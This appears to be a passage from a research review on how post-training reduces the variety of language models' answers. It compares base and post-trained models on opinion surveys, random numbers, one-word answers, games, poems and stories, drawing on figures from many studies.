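| Llama 1 | Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Llama 1 | Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma 7B IT | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
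| davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

The entropy of Americans' own answers was 0.99, so every base model's answers were more varied than the public's, and those of every post-trained model except Alpaca were less varied. If these entropies use natural logarithms, the effective number of answers for Llama 2 7B fell from about 3.3 to 1.8 after post-training, compared with 2.7 for Americans. The comparison between davinci-002 and GPT-3.5 Turbo is the least certain, because OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-3.5 Turbo comes from davinci-002.

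The base models' figures probably overstate their variety, because averaging over the five prompts adds entropy if the example answers sway the model. Averaging over option orders can do the same. Averaging can only raise the post-trained models' entropy too, so it cannot explain why they fell below the human figure. It may help explain why post-trained models generally had more entropy than people in the census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

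The shuffled control suggests that the post-trained models retained information about which answers are popular. For Llama 2 7B, shuffling increased the Jensen–Shannon distance by 0.08 before post-training and by 0.10 after it. In all six pairs, shuffling increased the distance at least as much for the post-trained model as for the base model. These differences are only a rough guide because the distance is not a linear scale. Still, the post-trained models seem to match the public less well mainly because their answers are more concentrated.

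Sorensen and colleagues also gave the models a personality questionnaire, with items such as how accurately "Make friends easily" describes the respondent. Entropy fell here too in every pair except the uncertain OpenAI one. Gemma's fell from 1.47 to 0.41, a bigger drop than on the opinion questions. Raters' politics, or training on handling political subjects, would not obviously narrow answers about making friends. This counts against the narrowest form of hypothesis (c), in which the cause affects only contested subjects. However, training an assistant to have a consistent, friendly character could still narrow its personality answers for a reason unrelated to stories or random numbers.

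Alpaca and Tulu both come from the same base model through supervised fine-tuning without preference optimization, but Tulu lost about three times as much entropy as Alpaca. The amount of narrowing therefore depends heavily on the training, and supervised fine-tuning alone can narrow opinion answers a great deal.

### Newer models

The models in that comparison date from 2023 and early 2024, but the narrowing also appears in newer open models. In Ziaei's 2026 study of the Llama 3.1 family, answers again went from more spread out than people's to less spread out, although Ziaei's ratio measures the answers of simulated respondents, not the models' default answers. Free-form answers to contested questions also became less varied during the post-training of Olmo 3.

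Evidence about the best-known commercial models is less direct because their developers generally do not release the base versions. In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how well several of these models predicted the split between positive, neutral and negative attitudes within demographic groups. With no examples in the prompt, the Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 1.65 for GPT-4o and 1.33 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a few examples, the distances fell to 1.18 and 1.12. The models' predictions were therefore wrong, and the prompt affected them, but these distances do not measure whether the models had narrowed.

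### Average, spread and differences between people

Several changes can make a model's answers less like the public's. The average answer can shift, for example towards liberal views. The answers can narrow, so that one option gets nearly all the probability. When the model simulates many people, those people can become more alike. These changes may have different causes, though studies often report all of them as a loss of diversity.

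When a question has only two options, the average answer determines the spread. A model that moves from a 50/50 split to 90/10 shifts its average and also loses spread. On a scale with more options, either can change without the other. Answers centred on the middle of a five-point scale could move towards agreement and stay just as spread out, or they could all gather at the middle without changing the average.

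The group scores in OpinionQA contain signs of both a shift and a loss of spread.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The base model matched poorer people better than richer ones, and the post-trained model did the reverse. The post-trained model also matched both liberals and conservatives less well than the base model did, but the drop was larger for conservatives. A shift towards liberal views cannot explain the worse match with liberals, but the concentration of the model's answers can, because liberals disagree among themselves and a model that always gives one answer matches poorly with any group whose members disagree.

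Santurkar and colleagues tested this by sharpening each group's distribution of answers until its most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates much better than the real ones. Anyone who looked only at each group's most common answer would have concluded that the model represented Democrats very well.

They also noticed that the groups the model matched best resembled the workers who had rated responses for an earlier OpenAI model, many of whom were young and had college degrees. If such workers caused the shift, the cause would be specific to opinions. It would not by itself explain why the answers became so concentrated, since the workers presumably disagreed with each other too. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and found no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model most resembled.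 They reported this check only for the average match, so it does not show how more RLHF affects the spread of answers.

### Simulated people who all think alike

Researchers can test a model's steerability by telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. This can replace one narrow set of answers with another, so that the model's answers vary less than those of the group it is imitating. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent and "depends on the situation" 67 percent. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 74 percent and "morally acceptable" got 0.5 percent. Among Russians surveyed, about 31 percent chose "morally unacceptable" and 42 percent chose "morally acceptable".

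Simulated survey answers can have the correct overall split even when differences between people have been lost. If 100 simulated voters each toss a coin every time they are asked about a tax, a single poll will show a split of about 50/50. The poll would show about the same split if half of the voters always supported the tax and half always opposed it, but only this second group contains people with different opinions. A researcher can tell the two groups apart by asking each simulated voter more than once.

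In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) simulated 150 people per model and asked each person twice which colour best fitted each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Their score compares the distance between one person's two answers with the distance between different people's answers. It is zero if the two distances are the same. Real participants scored 15.82. No model came near this, and preference optimization lowered the models' scores by 0.495 on average.

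That drop is statistically clear but is only about 3 percent of the human score, so most of the gap was probably there already. The study cannot show whether the gap arose in supervised fine-tuning or was present in the base model. Four of its five pairs compare a fine-tuned model with a preference-optimized one, and the researchers excluded the only base model because too many of its answers were invalid.

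In a second experiment, the researchers asked which of two items was more similar to a third, for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each item. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. The models mostly scored lower, and preference optimization reduced their scores by 0.079. The simulated people agreed with each other no more often than real people do, but the variation in their answers was mostly noise that did not form distinct points of view.

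Most models also showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues suggest that developers may target political concepts more heavily in post-training, which would support hypothesis (c), but they did not test this. Placing unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased the diversity score more than describing a person's race, age, home town and job did. Demographic descriptions may not contain much of what makes people associate different colours with a word. All the models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so larger ones might simulate people better.

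### Narrowing that comes from prediction itself

A simulated population can also lose spread for a reason unrelated to post-training. Suppose 60 percent of people with a certain description favour a policy. A predictor that must give one answer per person will be right most often if it always answers "favour". It will then be right 60 percent of the time, but its answers will have no spread. If it instead answers at random in a 60/40 ratio, it will reproduce the spread but be right only 52 percent of the time. The less a description reveals about a person, the stronger this trade-off is.

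In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan after the 2024 elections. They gave three recent open models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and had the models predict the answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained two ordinary statistical predictors on part of the same survey. A logistic regression used only demographics, while a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, also used the 28 answers.

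| Predictor | Exact answers correct | Spread compared with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |

The spread column is a ratio of standard deviations, like Ziaei's. Both statistical predictors lost spread, although neither had been through post-training. Two of the language models kept more spread than the random forest. Removing refusal behaviour from the language models had mixed effects on their spread.

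The amount of narrowing also depended heavily on the question. For ratings of the idea of a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections, the random forest kept only 20 percent of the human spread and the language models kept 32 to 46 percent. For ratings of Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party, which are fairly easy to predict from a person's other political answers, all four kept at least 83 percent.

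The language models' prompts included the percentages of the whole population that had given each answer, which may have kept their predictions from narrowing further. Ku and colleagues tested no base models, so their results cannot show how much spread post-training had removed. The results do show that a ratio below 1 is normal for anything that predicts individuals from limited information.

The ratio of 0.59 that Ziaei reports for the fine-tuned model lies between those of the two statistical predictors, so it is not in itself a sign of damage. The fall from 1.22 in the base model still needs explaining, even allowing for noise in the base model's answers, because both models worked from the same descriptions.

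The same argument does not explain the concentration in OpinionQA or in the comparison by Sorensen and colleagues. Those studies recorded the full probabilities and did not force the model to choose one answer, so a model that knew opinion was split 60/40 could have put 60 percent on one option and 40 percent on the other. These default probabilities are therefore a better basis for comparison with random numbers than predictions about individuals are.

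### Opinions in written answers

People rarely ask an assistant to choose a letter from A to E, and a model that can write freely can answer in other ways. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) collected five answers from Llama 2 7B and its Chat version to each of 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, and used GPT-4 to classify each answer as yes, no, both or other. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the Chat version mostly presented both sides and took the same stance more consistently across samples.

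The paper's title uses two terms from Sorensen and colleagues. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers, over many samples, split in the same proportions as a population's. It has Overton pluralism if a single response covers the whole range of reasonable views. Llama 2 Chat lost distributional pluralism and gained some Overton pluralism. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. On a separate set of open-ended questions, the base model's responses sometimes contained material that the Chat version left out, but GPT-4 rated most of those responses unhelpful.

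This is the best evidence that a loss of variety across samples can overstate what a user loses. Someone who reads one balanced answer may learn about more viewpoints than someone who reads one short reply from the base model. But a model that answers "both" every time has still narrowed to one stance, much as text-davinci-002 did when janus asked whether bugs are real. It would also poorly represent a population in which many people firmly answer yes or no. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), which aims for distributional pluralism, accepts that other kinds of pluralism may be just as valuable in other settings.

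A multiple-choice test usually gives the model no way to present both sides. A model that concentrates on one letter may therefore not be as one-sided in its written answers. Santurkar and colleagues left this question open.

Book reviews fall between opinions and creative writing, since a reviewer takes a position but also chooses what to discuss and how. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, asked models for ten reviews of each of 742 books and compared them with ten human reviews per book from Goodreads. They used a classifier to mark each review as positive or negative, then counted the books whose average was above 0.95. With at most ten reviews per book, an average that high means every review was marked positive.

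Among the human reviews, 2.8 percent of books met this standard. The figure was 5.9 percent for the base version of Llama 2 13B and 44.7 percent for Vicuna, the same base model after supervised fine-tuning. It was 82.1 percent for Llama 2 Chat, which was also trained with RLHF, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the prompt asked Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person, its figure fell to 58.1 percent, still far above the human figure.

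Wu and colleagues suspect that RLHF is mainly responsible, because people tend to prefer positive text. That preference alone would be enough to make the reviews uniformly positive. But Llama 2 Chat's reviews of a given book also covered a narrower range of topics than the human reviews did. A preference for positive text does not obviously explain this narrower range, which looks more like the repetition that researchers find in stories. So the reviews fit hypothesis (b) fairly well, with one cause making the verdicts positive and another making the content more alike, though the study did not separate the two experimentally.

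## Testing random numbers and one-word choices

Asking a model to pick a number from 1 to 30 or to name a tree serves as a control for raters' values. Raters who like cheerful text could have made book reviews more positive, and raters with similar politics could have made survey answers more alike. Those explanations don't apply here, because 17 is no more moral, safe or helpful than 18, and oak is no better an answer than birch. If post-training narrows these answers too, something in it reduces variety independently of values.

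These tasks control for moral and political preferences, but not for a preference for familiar answers. People who write or rate responses may still find 7 a more natural reply than 1, or oak more natural than baobab.

### One base model and four post-trained versions

West and Potts kept the base model fixed and varied the post-training. They used Llama 3.1 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three post-trained versions came from the Tulu 3 project, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after the full programme, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own post-trained version.

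The base models already gave 7 slightly more often than any other number, so the preference may have begun before post-training. But the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread on a chi-squared measure, which adds up squared departures from evenness. The larger models were further from even than the smaller ones in every version. For the smaller models, the researchers also raised the temperature until each post-trained version had at least as much entropy in its next token as the base model. The post-trained versions' numbers were still less even than the base model's, because much of the added probability went to tokens that were not valid answers.

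Asking for ten numbers in a single reply made the overall frequencies much more even, and the three large Tulu versions came closer to an even spread than the large base model did. They did this partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from the eleven numbers between 0 and 10 usually contain about three repeats, and only about one set in 650 contains none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained version most often produced none. People avoid repeats too, but in a preliminary test in Harrison's *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (2024), ChatGPT-3.5 repeated itself even less than people do.

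So a post-trained model can still produce the whole range when its earlier answers are in its context, but it has lost variety between separate replies. Similarly, Llama 2 Chat covered both sides of controversial questions within each reply but took the same stance from one reply to the next.

West and Potts then tested games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's move probabilities and countered the most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

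| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full programme | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

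The base models scored best everywhere, though they were far from random. In rock-paper-scissors, they tended to give their most likely move about half the probability, while a random player would give it a third. Meta's larger version was almost completely predictable in some rounds. All the post-trained versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

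These scores measure how predictable the models are rather than how well they would play against people, because ordinary opponents can't see a model's probabilities. A narrower range of stories might be defended as a better one, but narrowing has no such defence in these games, because a player who always hides in the same place is easier to find.

Poetry is a less neutral test, because people like some poems better than others. West and Potts collected four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones from the large base model, the full Tulu version and Meta's version. For each topic, crowdworkers compared pairs from a set of 15 poems, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate rounds. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the preferred poem on one, and the most pleasant poem on none.

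Overall preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences could therefore favour pleasant poems over original ones, although four topics are too few to establish this. Originality ratings also measure how unusual a poem seems rather than how often a model repeats itself, which the published poems show more directly. All five of the Meta version's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and its five about coffee share two opening lines.

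### Calculating the probability of every number

A few hundred samples can reveal a model's favourite number but are too few to measure well how often it gives rare ones. Ansari's direct calculation avoids this problem. It covers 18 families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using number ranges from 1–5 to 1–100.

1. Fix the prompt, which asks for a random integer between 1 and $N$ and nothing else. For the main comparison, the post-trained model's reply already begins with "Answer: ", so that the number should come next. The base model sees two worked examples and then "A:", which puts its answer in the same position.
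2. List two spellings of each number, with and without a space in front, because a model may treat these as different tokens.
3. For each spelling, multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.
4. Multiply the result by the probability that the model stops there. Without this step, the figure for 1 would include replies that go on to become 17.
5. Add the results for the two spellings.

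In symbols, if $\mathcal{T}(n)$ contains the spellings of the number $n$ and $v_i$ is the $i$th token of a spelling $v$, then

$$P(n)=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{T}(n)}\Big[\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{prompt},v_{<i})\Big]\,P(\text{stop}\mid\text{prompt},v).$$

Suppose a model writes 17 as two tokens, "1" and then "7". If "1" has a probability of 0.3, "7" after it has 0.5, and stopping there has 0.9, this spelling adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135 to the total probability of 17.

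The probabilities for all the numbers add up to less than 1, because the model might write something other than a number. Ansari calls their total the valid mass and divides by it to get a distribution over numbers alone. When the valid mass is low, that distribution means little. One Mistral base model's distribution looked more even than any in the main results, but the model gave a plain number only 2.7 percent of the time. Ansari left out every case with a valid mass below 10 percent.

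Ansari checked the method on only one small model, drawing 5,000 samples. The model gave its favourite number 58.7 percent of the time, compared with a calculated 57.9 percent. Two machines using different number formats produced the same favourite in 96.2 percent of comparisons.

When models picked numbers from 1 to 30, post-training changed Google's gemma-3-4b the most. Its total variation distance from an even spread rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum, and the post-trained model gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996. The table shows six of the 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, with Ansari's entropy figures converted to effective numbers of answers.

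| Model | Distance from even | Effective number of answers | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 → 0.966 | 28.5 → 1.0 | 5 → 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 → 0.960 | 16.8 → 1.0 | 17 → 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 → 0.623 | 28.8 → 6.5 | 25 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 → 0.739 | 15.4 → 6.4 | 17 → 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 → 0.520 | 29.1 → 13.4 | 19 → 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 → 0.260 | 28.3 → 24.4 | 17 → 17 |

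Every pair narrowed, but by very different amounts. SmolLM2 kept most of its variety and gemma-3-4b kept none. Survey answers also narrowed by different amounts. Tulu lost about three times as much entropy as Alpaca, which was trained from the same base model.

### New habits and old ones

Post-training also changed which numbers the models avoided. Base models gave multiples of ten about as often as an even spread would, with median rates between 0.92 and 1.12 of the even share once Ansari had set aside the ends of the range. In post-trained models the medians were between 0.00 and 0.12. Base models already gave the lowest and highest numbers only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between, and post-trained models almost never gave them. A preference for odd numbers was consistent only for the range 1–100, where 27 of 33 tests of post-trained models showed it. (Ansari tested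 most of these models twice, with and without the prepared start to the reply.)

Simple sharpening cannot fully explain these results. Squaring every probability and rescaling would make the base models even less likely to give 1 or 30, but would not change how they rank the numbers. In the table above, the top-ranked number changed for five of the six models.

The near-zero median for round numbers could partly reflect sharpening, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one number leaves little for any small group of others. But the most common favourite among base models for 1–100 was 50, so sharpening alone would probably have left several post-trained models with round favourites. It seems more likely that post-training taught the models something new about which numbers look random, unless the different prompt formats account for the change.

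Whatever the models learned, they did not all learn the same number.

| Range | Most common favourite, post-trained | Share of tests | Most common favourite, base | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3 | 91% | 3 | 81% |
| 1–10 | 7 | 85% | 7 | 69% |
| 1–20 | 14 | 36% | 15 | 31% |
| 1–30 | 17 | 42% | 17 | 38% |
| 1–100 | 42 | 39% | 50 | 25% |

When the range went above 10, no single number was the favourite in more than 42 percent of the tests of post-trained models. Even 17, which people often mention as a typical machine choice, became more likely after post-training in ten pairs of base and post-trained models and less likely in five. Post-trained models agreed most in the ranges where base models already agreed, so some of the agreement probably predates post-training.

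### How people choose numbers

People also prefer 7. A third of Britons chose it when the polling company YouGov asked for a number from 1 to 10, and respondents tended to avoid 1, 2, 9 and 10. Japanese participants also favoured it in experiments reported in *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array?*. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari uses for comparison, suggested that people want an answer that looks spontaneous. The ends of the range look too obvious, while 7 is odd and isn't a multiple of 3.

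Ansari notes that this account doesn't include avoiding round numbers, but informal evidence suggests that people do avoid them. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, describes a YouTube channel's survey in which 200,000 people chose numbers from 1 to 100. They favoured 7, 37, 73 and 77, and chose multiples of ten least often. A channel's audience is not a representative sample, and in a smaller Reddit poll, described in telescoper.blog's *What happens if you ask people to pick a number ‘at random’* (2018), the top three were 69, 77 and 7. Neither list includes 42. Post-trained models thus seem to share people's preference for numbers that look random more than their particular choices.

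One possible explanation is that post-training examples contain these human habits, but Ansari did not test this. The language of the prompt also matters. In Coronado-Blázquez's tests at a temperature of 2.0, Gemini 2.0 gave 7 every time when prompted in English but only 34 percent of the time in Japanese. Developers had no obvious reason to want that difference.

Coronado-Blázquez also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before answering. The model proposed using dice, coin tosses, the digits of π and Python programs that it could not run, and it sometimes considered about 40 numbers before choosing one. Its answers were among the most varied of the six models tested, but they were still very far from random.

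The human comparison also depends on asking for one number at a time. In *Not all numbers are equal*, Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014) analysed long sequences of numbers from 1 to 10 produced by adults, and found that they slightly favoured the lower half and chose 1, 2 and 3 especially often. People who avoid 1 in a single choice may therefore use it readily when they have to produce a hundred numbers.

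### One-word answers from 105 models

Unlike numbers, many categories of things have a natural best example. In *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 developers. Parikh told the models to answer in one word, and each model normally answered each request eight times in separate conversations. The OpenAI models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1.

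When asked for a tool, the models answered "hammer" 95 percent of the time, as often as they answered "oak" for a tree. They answered "rose" for a flower 92 percent of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. When asked only to "Pick a word", the models said "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

Moral content did not make answers more uniform. Agreement was lowest for virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23 percent of responses. This is weak evidence against values as the cause, because virtues have no single obvious example and a model trained to favour good conduct could name any of them. But the higher agreement in the other categories suggests that strong agreement does not require a moral motive.

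Most models also repeated themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight tries and GPT-6 Astra about 1.6, but Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged about five. The census could compare only a few open models with their base versions. In those, post-training generally brought the answers closer to the common choice.

When models did not give the most common answer, they tended to give the same alternative. Mustard made up 91 percent of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Answers also clustered when the prompt asked for something unusual. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits, compared with 4 for the plain request, but 44 percent of the answers were durian.

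### Checking for noise and common words

Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were among those of all the other models. If the others gave an answer $c$ times in $n$ replies, and $V$ different answers occurred in that category, the score is

$$-\log_2\frac{c+1}{n+V}.$$

Each additional bit means an answer is half as likely among the other models. Average scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. To test whether the ranking was noise, Parikh randomly split the categories in half 50 times and ranked the models on each half. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. Removing each model's relatives from the comparison barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.993.

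The answers were also stable over time. For the 41 models that Parikh could test again, the new answers diverged from the July answers by 0.031 bits per category, close to the 0.028 bits between two random halves of the same answers.

Sampling settings had a larger effect. Parikh repeated the requests at a temperature of 0, and 58 of the 105 services appeared to follow the setting. WizardLM-2, one of the more unusual models, lost 2.11 bits and became the most conventional. Its variety had come from wide sampling rather than an unusual first choice. Of 25 models whose reasoning could be switched off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

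Word frequency in ordinary text doesn't explain the models' agreement in most categories. The models' favourite answer was also the most common English word among their answers in only 14 of 96 categories. When asked for a vegetable, they answered "carrot" 92 percent of the time and "potato", a more common word, in only 4 of 828 answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in English frequency among the 122 words that the models picked.

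Word frequency had some influence, as the models generally chose more common words more often. But a program that picked among the same answers in proportion to their frequency would give the models' top answer only 12 percent of the time on average, whereas Parikh observed 63 percent.

### Comparing one-word answers with people's

The census shares 20 categories with psychologists' records of what people name first. In those categories, the most common answer made up, on average, 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of people's first responses. Oak was the first tree named by 31 percent of people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 percent, but the models gave it 3 times in 828 answers. The clearest exception was countries. The people were American undergraduates, and 66 percent of them named the United States, while the models almost never did.

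Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with full human data, to remove the effect of repetition within models. The leading answer then took 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of people's. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people.

The two tests still don't match perfectly. People listed as many examples as they could, and they were a narrow group of undergraduates who answered around 2004. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

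### Shared words and separate numbers

Post-trained models mostly share their favourite words but, beyond the smallest ranges, not their favourite numbers. Counting one vote per model, 75 percent chose the most popular word, whereas for ranges above 10 the most popular number came up in 36 to 42 percent of tests. The choice of models may explain some of this difference, since the census consists largely of big commercial assistants and Ansari's models are small and open. The 14 word categories also lean towards ones with an obvious best example, and agreement on virtues or reptiles was as weak as for large ranges of numbers.

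Narrowing and the choice of favourite probably have partly separate causes. Most texts that mention a typical tree may point to oak, so different models settle on the same answer. No number between 1 and 30 stands out in the same way, so small differences in training can decide which one a model favours. The census cites a study of random generation by Samanta, Holtzman and West that likewise describes supervised fine-tuning as fixing a model on answers already present in the base model. However, Ansari's round numbers show that post-training can also change how those answers rank.

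The same separation could apply to opinions. A general process might concentrate a model's survey answers, as it does its numbers, while raters' politics or deliberate training determines which answer the model favors. This would be a form of hypothesis (b), with a shared cause for the lost spread and a separate one for the shift in the average. The three main studies here included no political questions, so they cannot show whether the two kinds of narrowing vary together. SmolLM2 would be a good model to test because it kept most of its variety in numbers. If its opinions still narrowed sharply, a common cause would be harder to defend.

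## Testing stories and brainstorming

Readers prefer some stories to others, so post-training could narrow a model's stories by teaching it to write the kind readers like. That would not explain narrowed random numbers, because nobody has a reason to prefer 17 to 18. Stories are also harder to compare than numbers, because two stories can have the same plot without sharing a sentence.

### Separating plot from wording

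In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up!*, a man on his way to the station asks a policeman for directions. The policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and collected 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark. The endings phrase the directions differently, so counting repeated phrases would miss much of the repetition.

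Xu and colleagues designed a measure of repeated plot events, which they call the Sui Generis score:

1. Divide a story into short segments, of 30 or 50 words depending on the kind of story.
2. Cut the story off after segment $j$ and have a model write 20 new continuations from there. Do this for every $j$.
3. Take a later segment $i$ and have GPT-4 judge whether each continuation contains a similar event, ignoring names, objects and dates. The share that do is $p_{i,j}$.
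4. Average the negative logarithms of these shares, giving more weight to continuations that started earlier:

$$SG_i=\frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^{j}},\qquad \lambda=0.9 .$$

An event lowers the score more if the model reproduces it after reading only the opening than if it does so after reading most of the story. An event scores 0.69 if it appears in half of the continuations from every point, and 3.00 if it appears in one in 20. An event that never recurs would have an infinite score, but the published examples show 13.82, the score for an event that appears in one in a million continuations. A story's average therefore depends heavily on how many of its segments never recur.

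The test used 50 story prompts from Reddit and the openings of 50 television plot summaries from Wikipedia, each with a human-written original. Stories by GPT-4 and by Meta's post-trained Llama 3 70B scored far lower than the originals, by more than 6 points for Llama 3. GPT-4 reproduced Llama 3's plots almost as readily as Llama 3 did. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations used to score a sample of Llama 3's stories, the scores rose by only 0.6 points for the plot summaries and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts.

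The measure seems to detect plot rather than phrasing. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the average judgement of four people, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity. When Xu and colleagues had a model paraphrase ten human-written stories, the score fell by 4 percent, while perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text's words are, fell by 15 percent.

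The comparison with people is less reliable. A human story scores well if the model rarely writes its events, but Xu and colleagues did not measure how often other people would write them. If everyone who read Kafka's opening imagined the same ending, that ending would still score well as long as GPT-4 never produced it. The models' low scores are good evidence that they repeat their own plots, but the gap between human and model scores does not measure how much more varied people's stories are.

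In longer texts, how similar two answers seem also depends on how they are written. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people rate 90 pairs of answers for overall similarity, and later for similarity of meaning and of form separately. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning and only 0.140 with those of form. Using the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation with meaning to 0.606. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

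### Repeated names and settings

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), an early study of repetitive stories, compared three post-trained OpenAI models. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had only supervised fine-tuning. The second, text-davinci-003, also had RLHF, and the newest, gpt-3.5-turbo, had further training for conversation. Hamilton's prompts described an author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, along with a reader and a type of story. All the combinations produced 4,374 stories, or 1,458 per model.

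Hamilton then ran software that groups texts into topics when they share vocabulary. It found no coherent topic in most of the stories from the two older models. The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo fell into more topics, some as specific as "kofi, tree, village, man", which indicates more repetition because the software only finds a topic when several stories resemble each other. Names such as Amara, Rachel and Mary kept appearing whichever author the prompt described.

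Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training had caused this. The study can't confirm that, because it included no base model and the three models may differ in many other ways. Its results also fit poorly with the simple account that RLHF causes the repetition, since text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF and its stories still looked more like the older model's.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) describes 20,000 stories by four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. At least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions, appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training set (about 4 percent) contained any of the 11 words, so the models were not simply matching how often the words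 appeared in such examples.

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* tentatively suggests that models may reuse a small set of safe characters and settings because developers train them to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. This untested cause would be specific to fiction and would have no obvious effect on random numbers or on answers about taxes.

### Open-ended requests from real users

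*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from records of real conversations with chatbots. Creative content was the most common category, at 58 percent, and 15.2 percent of the requests were for brainstorming or ideas. In the main test, each of 25 models answered the same 100 requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1.

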